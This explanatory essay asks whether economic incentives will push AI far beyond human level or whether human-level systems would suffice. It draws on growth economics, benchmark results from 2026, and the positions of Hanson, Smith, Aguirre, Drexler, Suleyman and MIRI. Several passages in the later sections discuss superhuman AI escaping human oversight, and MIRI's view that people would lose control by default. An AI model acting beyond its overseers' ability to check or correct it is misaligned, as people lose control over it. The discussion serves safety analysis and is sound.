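# Do economic incentives push AI far beyond human level, or are human-level systems enough?

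## What is being asked, and what human level means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software or proving theorems. For decades these systems outdid people only at narrow tasks like chess. As they have matched people at more tasks, economists, forecasters and AI researchers have begun to disagree about what comes next. Some expect development to level off near human ability, because systems that capable would meet most needs and further gains would earn little. Others expect competition, returns to scale and demand to push AI much further, and they see nothing in current training methods that would stop progress at human level.

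### What incentives produce and what society needs

The two sides often ask different questions. The descriptive question is what developers, their customers and governments will build, given what each stands to gain. The evaluative question is what level of AI would be enough for society. Market data and forecasts bear directly on the first, but the second also requires a standard for what counts as enough. A person with an incurable disease may set that standard higher than someone who wants cheaper accounting.

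Both sides can be right, because human-level AI may be enough for the courts to work well even while the market pushes AI past that level. Suppose that AI drafts legal briefs as well as a good lawyer does, and that both parties to a lawsuit can afford it. The judge receives competent arguments from each of them, and the courts work at least as well as before. But a litigant with ten million dollars at stake will still pay for a system slightly better than the opponent's, and the opponent will then want one too. Developers can earn money from both.

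Incentives can also fall short of what society needs. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by the research project AI Impacts, traces an argument from the value of stronger systems to their creation. The argument requires that enough of the value go to whoever pays for a system, because otherwise they have no incentive to build it. A system that found cheap cures for diseases of the very poor, for example, might greatly benefit society but earn its developer little. AI Impacts expects developers to capture a substantial part of the value, as makers of commercial software do, but treats this step as relatively uncertain because social or legal consequences could cancel the gain.

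### Five ways to exceed a person

An AI system can surpass people in the quality of its best answer, in speed, in the number of copies that work at once, in cost, and in the breadth of tasks it covers. It can be at human level in quality and superhuman in the other four. For example, a system might give answers no better than a competent accountant's but work fifty times as fast. A company running 10,000 copies would get the work of 500,000 accountants, and the equivalent of one accountant's hour might cost a few cents. If the system were also a competent translator, programmer and radiologist, no living person would match its breadth.

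Computer hardware gives some reason to expect this pattern. AI Impacts, quoting the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's summary of Nick Bostrom, notes that neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while modern computers run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. This ratio shows only that machines aren't bound by biology's speed limit, not how much faster they would think, since one useful step of reasoning may take an enormous number of cycles. Copying software is also far easier than training another specialist. Whether quality can improve as much as speed depends on the task. AI Impacts grants that human performance already captures most of the value in jobs like making a booking, though a machine could still do them faster or more cheaply.

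Human level is harder to define across a broad range of tasks. AI Impacts points out that no single person reaches human level if that means matching any person at any task. Humanity as a whole does, but AI Impacts counts the cost of each task as the labour of the one person who does it, not the upkeep of the whole species. The definitions below follow the same logic.

Human-level AI does virtually every cognitive task about as well as a skilled human, at no higher cost. Modestly superhuman AI does somewhat better work than the best humans on many tasks, but experts can still follow and check it. Far-superhuman AI exceeds the best humans, and organised groups of them, by a wide margin on most tasks where such a margin is possible. At all three levels, speed, number of copies and running cost can vary independently of quality, except that human-level AI can't cost more than a skilled human.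 AI Impacts uses "superhuman" more loosely, for systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it on some, which covers both of the higher levels.

The comparison with groups matters because a good research institute already outperforms any one of its members. It also shows that the line between having more or faster workers and having better ones is blurry, since ten thousand competent researchers who can fit decades of work into a year may find an answer that none of them would have reached alone. A large enough population of human-level systems could therefore produce far-superhuman results on problems where effort adds up, even if no single copy is cleverer than a skilled person. People who say that human-level AI would be enough may be picturing such a population, while those who disagree may be picturing a single system.

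Human level is also a range, since skilled people differ a good deal from the best. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputes the common argument that this range must be narrow, and that AI will cross it almost at once, because the brains of the slowest and the sharpest humans are nearly identical. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may barely crawl, but an afternoon's repair makes it fast because nearly all the design work is already done. Someone building a first, primitive car can't infer from this how soon that car will be fast. If harmful mutations account for much of the variation in human intelligence, slower brains resemble the broken rocket car. Grace allows that a better account of the variation could support a stronger conclusion. Until then, the similarity of human brains gives little reason to rule out years in which AI is employable but mediocre.

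None of these levels has a number attached. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. Scores on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. Phrases such as "a wide margin" therefore rest on comparisons with people, namely whether the AI beats the best expert, whether it beats a team of experts, and whether experts can still find its mistakes.

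### Marginal return, complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

A pizza kitchen is enough to explain the economics that the dispute relies on. Each cook prepares ten pizzas an hour and each oven bakes twenty. With C cooks and V ovens, hourly output Q is whichever capacity is smaller:

Q = min(10C, 20V)

With one oven, the first cook makes ten pizzas, the second makes ten more, and a third adds nothing. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from a little more of it with everything else held fixed. Here the marginal return to cooks drops from ten pizzas to zero because the oven has become the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits output however plentiful the others are. Cooks and ovens are complements, inputs that need each other to be useful. A machine that prepares pizzas as a cook does is a substitute for the cook, so the owner can pick the cheaper of the two. Having more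 of one complement also makes the other more valuable. With four cooks, for example, a second oven raises output from twenty pizzas to forty.

The marginal return to intelligence is how much more of some result a further increase in AI ability produces, with everything else fixed. It differs from the total value of AI. A restaurant can't operate without its first cook, but it may gain nothing from a third. Similarly, human-level AI could transform an economy even if the next increase in ability earned very little.

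Whether extra ability raises output depends on what it can be used for. Suppose a kitchen has three cooks and one oven that bakes twenty pizzas an hour, and the owner replaces one cook with the best chef in the world. Output stays at twenty if the chef only prepares pizzas faster, but rises to thirty if the chef works out how to bake thirty an hour in the same oven. Much of the disagreement about the value of superhuman AI is about whether it would relieve bottlenecks like the oven or only speed up the other steps, and the answer may well differ between drug development and tax returns.

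### Where AI systems stood at the end of 2026

The quality of AI's work has risen fastest in mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that five years earlier, researchers at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, celebrated a model that scored 55% on a test of grade-school problems, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. In 2023 the company's top model got 700 points out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell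 the strongest models apart.

Epoch's next test, described in Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were still open in August 2026, and AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. OpenAI has claimed results well beyond any benchmark. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company announced on 26 October 2026 a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis about the speed of algorithms, and a proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework in physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It published the AI's output for the Kakeya and algorithm results but held back the 1,147-page Yang-Mills proof while a committee of five physicists considers it, so outsiders cannot yet judge that claim. Even so,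 the Tier 4 result alone puts the best systems above nearly all humans on hard mathematics problems. Mathematicians complain that the new papers are almost impenetrable, which suggests that, in this one field, AI is already close to producing work that experts cannot check.

Results on long tasks are less even. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person an hour. In January, METR (2026) estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a correction in March lowered the values of recent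 models by up to 20%. METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of task length can also be unequal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

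Inside AI companies, where tasks are messier, the same kind of system does far worse. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 edition, estimates that from March to October the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents (AI systems that act over many steps) completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to estimate how long a task systems can complete with 80% success, a stricter standard. He gets about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reaches four hours at 80% success, which is 15 times the OpenAI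 length and about 27 times the Google one. Naam gets larger gaps, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, because he compares the company data with task lengths extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times quicker, but a tenfold correction would close none of these gaps. Naam's figures are good evidence that systems are unreliable on real work, but weaker evidence of a plateau, because OpenAI's success rates on both groups of tasks at least doubled in seven months.

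Work that calls for judgment lags too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published on 20 November. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same summary says METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the safest reading is that the models are near the threshold of usefulness. The lag is probably due to how developers train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics,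 where a computer can check the answer and training can reward correct ones automatically.

The newest release, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fits the pattern. When it came out in November, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown claimed that it surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi agrees that it solves extremely hard problems but finds it poor at working out what the user wanted. He also reports mostly negative feedback from people who feel they have enough artificial intelligence and would like some wisdom.

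By the definitions above, the systems of late 2026 are not yet human-level AI because their abilities are not broad enough, although their best mathematics is already superhuman. If that unevenness lasts, AI's strongest skills will be far above human level by the time its weakest reach the level of a skilled person. Anyone who forecasts that AI will "level off near human ability" therefore has to specify which abilities they mean.

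## The case that human-level systems would be enough

People who think human-level AI would be enough argue that most unmet needs come from skilled labour that is scarce or costly, from methods that spread slowly, and from physical limits such as the time a drug trial takes. Patients wait months for a specialist, small firms can't afford good lawyers, and a factory may need decades to learn what a rival abroad already knows. In their view, AI that does a skilled person's work, and that its owners can copy and run cheaply, would end the labour shortage. Making each copy more intelligent would then bring little extra benefit, because drug trials would still take as long as patients need to recover. It would also make the AI more dangerous, because people could no longer follow its work well enough to supervise it.

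Several writers defend parts of this argument, but none defends all of it. The economist Robin Hanson and the economics writer Noah Smith argue that very large gains don't depend on smarter individual minds. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, want systems that do limited tasks, though they expect those systems to do them far better than people. The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes closest to the whole argument, because he wants governments to stop development before it produces general, autonomous systems that surpass human experts.

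### Skilled labour as the main shortage

Hanson set out the claim about labour in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He begins with diminishing returns: if engineers keep improving one part of a tractor, the whole tractor gains less each time, and the same is true of one sector in an economy. Even radical nanotechnology, he argues, would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American output. Labour accounts for much more of the economy. About two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and much of the rest pays indirectly for work, as when a company's profits reflect its founder's earlier efforts. Hanson therefore calls human time and attention the economy's one permanent shortage.

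The wage share shows that cheap skilled labour would affect most of the economy, but not that every unmet need comes from a lack of labour. More doctors could treat patients on a waiting list, but a patient with a disease that nobody understands needs new knowledge, which more researchers may or may not produce. Wages also pay for lifting, driving and nursing, which AI can take over only with capable robots.

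Slow diffusion is easier to see in 2026. Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, thinks AI is already smarter than people, yet he finds daily life almost unchanged. People still commute and collect their pay, employment has held up, and productivity growth has been decent but not remarkable. He quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions for the slow change. If she is right, the world lacks ways to use the ability it already has. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, cites a bolder judgment by the economist Michael Webb, a former researcher at the AI company DeepMind, that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth without any larger successors.

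Webb gave an opinion without a calculation, and there is another explanation for the quiet economy. The systems of late 2026 still fail at many real tasks, so firms may be waiting for AI that is as reliable as a skilled employee. But this explanation gives no reason to want more than human level either, because AI that matched good employees would be reliable enough.

### Workers that factories can make

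Hanson's best-known scenario uses machines no cleverer than people. A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of one person's brain. Its makers would scan the brain cell by cell and simulate how each cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, so that the model behaves as the original person would. The em would have only that person's abilities, but on fast hardware it would work more quickly. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines training one em for a job and copying it a million times. In IEEE Spectrum, he guesses that the first em might cost many billions of dollars to build, its first copy millions, and its millionth copy thousands or less.

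The effect on growth comes from removing a bottleneck. According to Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), also by Hanson, each past economy ran short of something it could not quickly make more of. Foragers ran short of food sources, and farmers ran short of good land. Industrial economies have plenty of land and can build machines quickly, but they can't raise and train skilled workers as quickly. In the pizza kitchen, the owner can order ovens whenever she likes but has to wait twenty years for each new cook, so extra ovens stand idle. If a factory can make cooks as fast as it makes ovens, the kitchen can keep doubling.

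A little algebra shows how fast. Let K be the value of all the machines in an economy, including the hardware that runs the copied workers. Let a be the output that each dollar of K yields in a month after upkeep, and let s be the share of output that owners reinvest. Then

monthly growth rate of K = s × a

With a fixed number of human workers, each dollar of capital yields less as machines pile up, and growth slows. If factories can copy workers too, the yield stays about the same until land or raw materials run short. If $100 of machines and copied workers yields $10 a month and the owners reinvest all of it, the economy doubles in a little over seven months. Hanson expects it to double in a month, a week or even less. To double in a month, the same $100 would have to yield $100 a month, so the economy would have to produce the equivalent of its entire stock of equipment every month. Copyable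 labour makes such growth possible, but the rate depends on how quickly factories can reproduce themselves.

Hanson also argues from history. He estimates that growth became about 250 times faster when farming replaced foraging and 60 times faster when industry replaced farming. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and he infers that after a similar jump it would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by his two factors gives a slower range of about three weeks to three months. Two earlier jumps are thin evidence for a third, and Hanson warns against confidently expecting past patterns to continue.

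Hanson has a better explanation of why human level would be a threshold at all. Most mental tasks in an economy are complements, so when machines take over a few of them, the remaining human tasks become more valuable and people remain the bottleneck. Hanson compares automation to rising water, which for a long time covers only a few more tasks with each rise. It then reaches a wide plateau where most human jobs sit at nearly the same height, and one more small rise floods them all. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he finds this sequence in a simple growth model. Human wages rise at first, while machines mostly complement people, and can fall later, once machines mostly replace them. He concludes in IEEE Spectrum that very fast growth needs only machines that do most important mental tasks as well as humans do.

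However, "as well as humans" here means something close to as well as the best humans. Hanson expects companies to train a few machines intensely and copy only the best trainees. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, describes billions or even trillions of copies in each of many competing clans, all descended from about 1,000 people. Another review, on Econlib, also stresses that the copies come from a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity. Hanson's scenario therefore supports the claim that nobody needs minds above the human range, but not the claim that anyone would settle for average ones.

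Growth this fast could meet many needs, but people would need a way to pay for what it produces. Hanson predicts that once an em costs much less than a human needs to live on, ems will take over nearly all work and most humans will retire on investments in the new economy. People without investments would need support from a government or a relative. Human-level machines might then be enough to make society rich while leaving some people poor, and smarter machines wouldn't change that.

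### What computers add to human intelligence

In Noahpinion, Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion without relying on brain scans. He thinks the returns to individual intelligence may diminish near human level, though this is unproven. The AI researcher François Chollet has conjectured the same, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it for many real-world tasks. Smith gives three reasons to expect large gains from AI even if returns do diminish.

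One argument that human-level systems would be enough is that they can be copied. The supply of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, while a country can run more AI agents by building more data centres. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. Each person could end up directing many AI agents, none of them smarter than their owner.

His next reason concerns tacit knowledge, skill that people have but can't write down. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. No employee can explain how the firm does it, because each knows a few different tricks and may not notice using them. Chinese refiners of rare earths, the metals that go into magnets and electronics, built up similar know-how over four decades. Smith suggests that a lagging American refinery could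 record everything its workers do with smart glasses, gloves and sensors. AI would search the recordings for small improvements, and the plant would try them and keep the ones that worked.

This would speed up diffusion, since lagging firms could catch up in years instead of decades. Smith notes that firms may innovate less if rivals can copy their methods more easily. He doesn't name a factory that has caught up this way, so the size of the effect is a guess. Each trial in a refinery also takes as long as the chemistry does, so even very fast analysis can shorten the process only so much.

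Smith's last reason is that some regularities, which he calls cloud laws, are real and usable but too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. Researchers spent decades looking for the principles behind human language and made little progress. Language models now write fluently, though nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith wonders whether turbulence, plasmas and perhaps economies work the same way. If they do, AI could control them by holding huge amounts of data in memory at once, without reasoning any better than a person.

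Of the three, cloud laws least support the claim that human level is enough. Copying and tacit knowledge require only many competent systems. But a system that controls a plasma using patterns no team of physicists could find would be far superhuman at that task, whatever its score on an intelligence test. If Smith is right about cloud laws, people can gain a great deal without cleverer reasoning, but some of the gain comes from machines that do what no group of humans can.

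### A million competent engineers or one brilliant one

A worked example shows what copies can and can't replace. Suppose a competent human engineer costs $150,000 a year and an AI copy does the same work for $15,000. Suppose also that a brilliant engineer does ten times as much work in the same time. Ability has no natural unit, as Lewis argued, so "ten times as able" has to mean something like this.

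A million copies cost $15 billion a year and do the work of a million engineers. The brilliant engineer does the work of ten. If the job divides neatly into pieces, ten copies could replace the brilliant engineer for $150,000 a year, so the brilliant engineer is worth no more than the salary of one ordinary human engineer. Even if the million copies waste 99.9% of their effort on duplicated work and messages to each other, they still do as much as 1,000 engineers.

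That result depends on work that can be divided. Some jobs consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. Suppose a project would take a single competent engineer 100 years and a fraction q of it has to happen in sequence. With N copies the project takes

100 × (q + (1 − q)/N) years

If a project would take an ordinary person 100 years and a tenth of the work is sequential, a million human-level copies need almost exactly ten years, as does a brilliant engineer who works alone at ten times the ordinary speed. If more than a tenth is sequential, the engineer finishes first. But if a tenth is sequential and each copy also works ten times as fast as a person, the copies finish in about one year, unless the sequential steps involve physical delays, such as waiting for concrete to set.

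The example also favours the copies because it rules out copying the brilliant engineer. If both are software, the owner can run a million of either, and the brilliant system is the cheaper way to get ordinary work done as long as it costs less than ten times as much to run. Even a 1% productivity gain across a million copies adds as much work as 10,000 extra copies, which would cost $150 million a year. The ability to copy workers therefore makes their quality more valuable to their owner.

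Someone who thinks human-level systems are enough can accept that their owners have good reason to want better ones. The first million copies of a human-level AI engineer would end a shortage of engineers that has lasted for centuries. Making each copy ten times as productive would add to an already plentiful supply, and most towns that need a bridge would have one by then, so they may hardly notice the difference. They would notice progress on problems that no number of competent engineers could solve.

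### Problems that large numbers of people have not solved

Many able people have worked for decades on fusion power and ageing without solving either. Mathematics has clearer cases, such as the Jacobian Conjecture, a question about polynomials. According to Noahpinion, it stayed open for 87 years until an AI model disproved it in 2026. If effort by able people doesn't solve such problems, more effort at the same level of ability may not either.

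Whether it would depends on how a problem resists. Suppose that a competent engineer has a chance p of finding the key idea in a year, and that N copies search independently. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, a million copies have a 63% chance of success within the year, while a single engineer with ten times the chance has only one in 100,000. Many copies therefore do much better than one stronger engineer when success on each attempt is unlikely but possible. If the idea is out of reach for a competent engineer, p is zero, and even a trillion copies would fail. Nobody can tell by looking at an unsolved problem which kind it is.

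Those who think human-level AI is enough can reply that most hard problems have never had a large workforce. Few people have both the training to work on an obscure conjecture and the freedom to spend years on it, while a population of fast copies could do centuries of work within a year. Larger groups may also make each member more productive. Angle Journal reports that when a city doubles in size, its economic output per person tends to rise by 10%. Hanson expects ems to avoid the traffic congestion that limits cities, because they can meet without travelling.

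Another reply is that many problems remain unsolved because facts are missing. Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion, argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but doesn't produce new ones. A biologist who doesn't know what a protein does in living cells has to run an experiment, and a million competent assistants can run more experiments than one genius. This reply works well for medicine but not for mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments. The disproof of the Jacobian Conjecture is therefore some evidence that better reasoning matters, although it could also have come from a very long search by a system of ordinary ability.

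Smith gives a reason to think that human groups are a poor guide to what AI groups could do. A research team can use only the ideas that its members can each grasp and explain to one another, and explaining them is slow and loses detail. Copies of an AI system might avoid this limit if they shared data directly, but not if they sent each other written reports. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) is more optimistic about ordinary division of labour, which already lets organisations do more than any one member could.

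Copies have a weakness that human teams have to a lesser degree, which is that they may all miss the same thing. Let b be the chance that a certain kind of mind is blind to the idea a problem needs. The chance that N copies of that mind succeed is then

(1 − b) × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

If b is 90%, the copies never have more than a 10% chance of success, no matter how many there are. Shared blind spots also make the copies worse at checking each other's work. If an engineer tends to overlook a certain kind of metal fatigue, a million copies of that engineer will all approve a bridge design that is vulnerable to it.

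On problems of this kind, extra copies of the same model can't make up for missing ability, but a variety of minds can make up for some of it. If k kinds of mind have independent blind spots, and each has a probability b of being blind, the upper limit on success rises to 1 − b^k. Twenty kinds, each with a 90% chance of being blind, would have up to an 88% chance of success between them. Hanson's thousand original brains would do better still, since people with different upbringings and training tend to notice different things. AI models are probably less varied, because developers train them on much the same text with similar methods, so twenty models might have only a few different sets of blind spots. A more able model may also have fewer blind spots.

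### Keeping systems limited for safety

Even if more capable systems could solve some of these problems, they might not be worth the danger. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy (acting without oversight), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He would allow systems that have one of these properties to a high degree and, with great care, systems that have two. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was superhuman but could only play Go. He would accept a general assistant at human level if people direct it. He would forbid, at least for now, a system that works on its own across nearly all tasks at or above the level of top experts.

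Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI and expects people to lose surprisingly little by relying on them. He argues that physics already has physicists, and that they need better instruments. These instruments can be superhuman without being general. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Aguirre would also combine several limited systems into larger ones that people can monitor.

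He argues that more capable AI is more dangerous mainly because it is harder to oversee. People can't control something they can neither understand nor predict, he says, and someone who takes advice from a far cleverer system can't tell whether its reasons are good. This argument applies to AI whose work experts can no longer check, so it gives a specific reason to stop somewhere between modestly superhuman and far superhuman systems.

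Human-level systems aren't necessarily safe, and Aguirre doesn't claim that they are. Today, someone who wants a chemical weapon has to find and pay a team of chemists willing to commit a crime. A badly guarded AI model could supply the same expertise to anyone. A million cheap copies could also put people out of work without being cleverer than any of them. Partly for such reasons, Aguirre would limit the computing power that companies use to run AI as well as to train it, which would keep systems from working too fast. In Hanson's scenario, human-level AI is enough for copied workers to replace nearly everyone. That is close to what Aguirre wants to prevent, since Aguirre wants AI that is good enough to help people do their work.

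Aguirre admits that his plan would delay cures for many diseases. He answers that cures are of little use if AI leads to war or social collapse, and that almost everyone will still benefit if people later learn to build more powerful systems safely. Patients who die in the meantime won't benefit, so the strength of his answer depends on how likely such a catastrophe is and how long the delay would be, neither of which he quantifies.

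Drexler also wants limits, but on what each system does rather than how well it does it. He disputes the common assumption that very advanced AI must be a single agent pursuing its own goals. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a large and growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. He argues that people value AI for what it does, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that no single task requires every ability. Developing new services can itself be an AI service, so the collection as a whole can do everything a general agent could do for its users.

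Translation is Drexler's main example. A superb translation system may need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its job is to turn one text into another and then stop. Training that rewards quality and efficiency would remove any computation spent on other aims. Because developers build the services separately, they can test each one and use rival systems to check its work. Drexler also sees little reason for leaders to hand strategic decisions to AI, since good strategy depends more on quality than on speed, and people can choose among the plans that AI proposes.

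Much of this would make AI safer, but it isn't an argument for stopping at human level. Drexler expects the services to reach what he calls a superintelligent level, and automated AI research to speed up improvements to all of them. He rejects the idea that added quality brings little, and claims that people can have that quality without putting it all into one independent agent.

Some buyers may want a general agent anyway. An investor who just wants more money might prefer telling one system to earn it over directing a catalogue of services herself. Drexler concedes that people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Four years later, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything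 he had anticipated.

Suleyman's position is closer to Drexler's than to Aguirre's. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposes systems that mostly serve particular domains, such as medicine or energy, and have real limits on their autonomy. He argues that nobody has a convincing way to control a system that keeps getting smarter than the people in charge of it, and that those people would have to bring it under control again after every improvement. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reports that Microsoft will accept less capability than it could achieve in order to keep humans in control.

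Within a domain, however, Suleyman wants far more than human level. He reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of the cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges for its readers, while doctors solved at most about 20% and ordered many more expensive tests. These are Microsoft's own figures, and the advantage is probably smaller for ordinary patients, because the journal picks unusually hard cases. Even so, the results are evidence against the claim that added quality brings little benefit. A million copies of a doctor who solves a fifth of such cases would shorten the waiting list, but many patients with rare diseases would still leave without a diagnosis.

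Suleyman therefore agrees with this case on safety but disagrees that human quality is enough. His limit on scope is also loose, since one of his three leading applications is a cheap AI companion for everyone that would help with much of life, including learning, work and emotional support. He also acknowledges that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster and operate more freely, and that limits like his would therefore require coordination among companies and governments.

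## The case that incentives carry AI far beyond human level

Limits like Suleyman's need coordination only if some developers would gain by ignoring them, and many people expect that some would. The simplest form of their argument is that AI far beyond human level is possible and would be enormously valuable, so someone will build it. But a human-level system would already be enormously valuable, so the argument holds only if a developer who has one would profit by going further.

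### From possible to profitable

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts sets out the argument, starting with whether superhuman AI is possible. People exist, so physical systems can do every task that people do. People don't seem to be near the limit on many tasks, and an artificial mind would be free of some biological constraints, such as the size of a human head. A mind more capable than a human's is therefore very likely to be physically possible.

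That doesn't mean anyone could make one. A waterfall with every drop where Niagara's drops were ten minutes ago is physically possible, because it has existed, but nobody could build it. AI Impacts doubts that minds pose the same problem, since building the waterfall would require describing and placing matter with extreme precision. It also noted in 2022 that AI systems already did many human tasks at some level of performance, and AI's results in mathematics since then have made this part of the argument hard to dispute.

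In the remaining steps, AI Impacts values superhuman AI at no less than the scale of the global labour market, because such AI could do most human work better or more cheaply. It expects the makers to keep much of that value, so it concludes that someone will probably build superhuman AI at some point. However, it calls the incentive step "relatively uncertain" because of possible social or legal costs.

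Someone who expects AI to level off near human ability could accept all of this, because AI Impacts' loose definition of superhuman requires a substantial lead on only some tasks. A human-level system that also does arithmetic a million times faster than an accountant meets that definition.

The estimate of value has a similar gap. Suppose that skilled people do a certain kind of work for $100 billion a year, and that human-level AI does it equally well for $10 billion, saving buyers $90 billion. Now suppose that a far-superhuman system costs the same to run and produces results worth an extra $3 billion. Its total value is $93 billion, close to the $100 billion paid for the labour it replaces, but the step up from human level is worth only $3 billion. If the stronger system also found a cure worth $500 billion, the step would be worth far more. The labour market is the same size in both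 cases, so we can't use its size to tell which case is closer to the truth.

In symbols, let V₁ be the value of a human-level system and V₂ the value of a stronger one. Let s be the share of the difference that the developer keeps, and C the extra cost of the stronger system, including any legal and social costs. A developer that already has the human-level system gains from building the stronger one if

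s × (V₂ − V₁) > C

AI Impacts argues that V₂ is large, while people who expect a plateau think that V₂ − V₁ is small, and both can be right. AI Impacts makes an exception for the case where the best feasible AI is barely more able than human-level AI, but the gap in value can be small even when the gap in ability is huge. For example, a system that could win a Nobel Prize would be no better than a human-level one at reserving a restaurant table.

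Lack of trust could make C grow with ability. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of weaknesses in the argument that AI could cause human extinction, Grace (2022) points out that employers have reason to avoid a system whose behaviour they can't predict, even if it would have done the job well. Advice from a far-superhuman system would be especially hard to check, as Aguirre warned. Grace thinks a large enough advantage could outweigh this mistrust, so anyone who expects far-superhuman AI needs a separate reason to think that the advantage keeps growing.

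### No natural stopping point

One common reason to expect AI to pass human level quickly is that nothing about the technology makes that level special. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in a 2015 talk quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. He imagined AI reaching the intelligence of a mouse after many years of hard work, then a chimpanzee, then a village idiot, and moments later surpassing the physicist Ed Witten.

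Human intelligence stopped at its current level largely because of biological constraints that have little to do with how intelligent a system can be. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, points to the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. It also quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who answered "Yes, but only briefly" to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.

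The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, uses the same argument as a warning. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes a book by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares, who expect people to lose control of superhuman AI by default. MIRI's *The Problem* uses the board game Go to support the claim that AI has no ceiling at human level. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

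AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Training strengthened whatever moves helped it win, whether or not a person could have found them. Mathematics can work similarly, because a proof-checking program will accept a correct proof however hard it was to find. Training for other skills depends more on human judgment. If people train a model by rating its advice, they can't reward improvements they don't recognise. The argument is therefore strong for games, proofs and much of programming, but weaker for skills like business strategy, where real-world feedback is slow and people have to judge the plans in the meantime.

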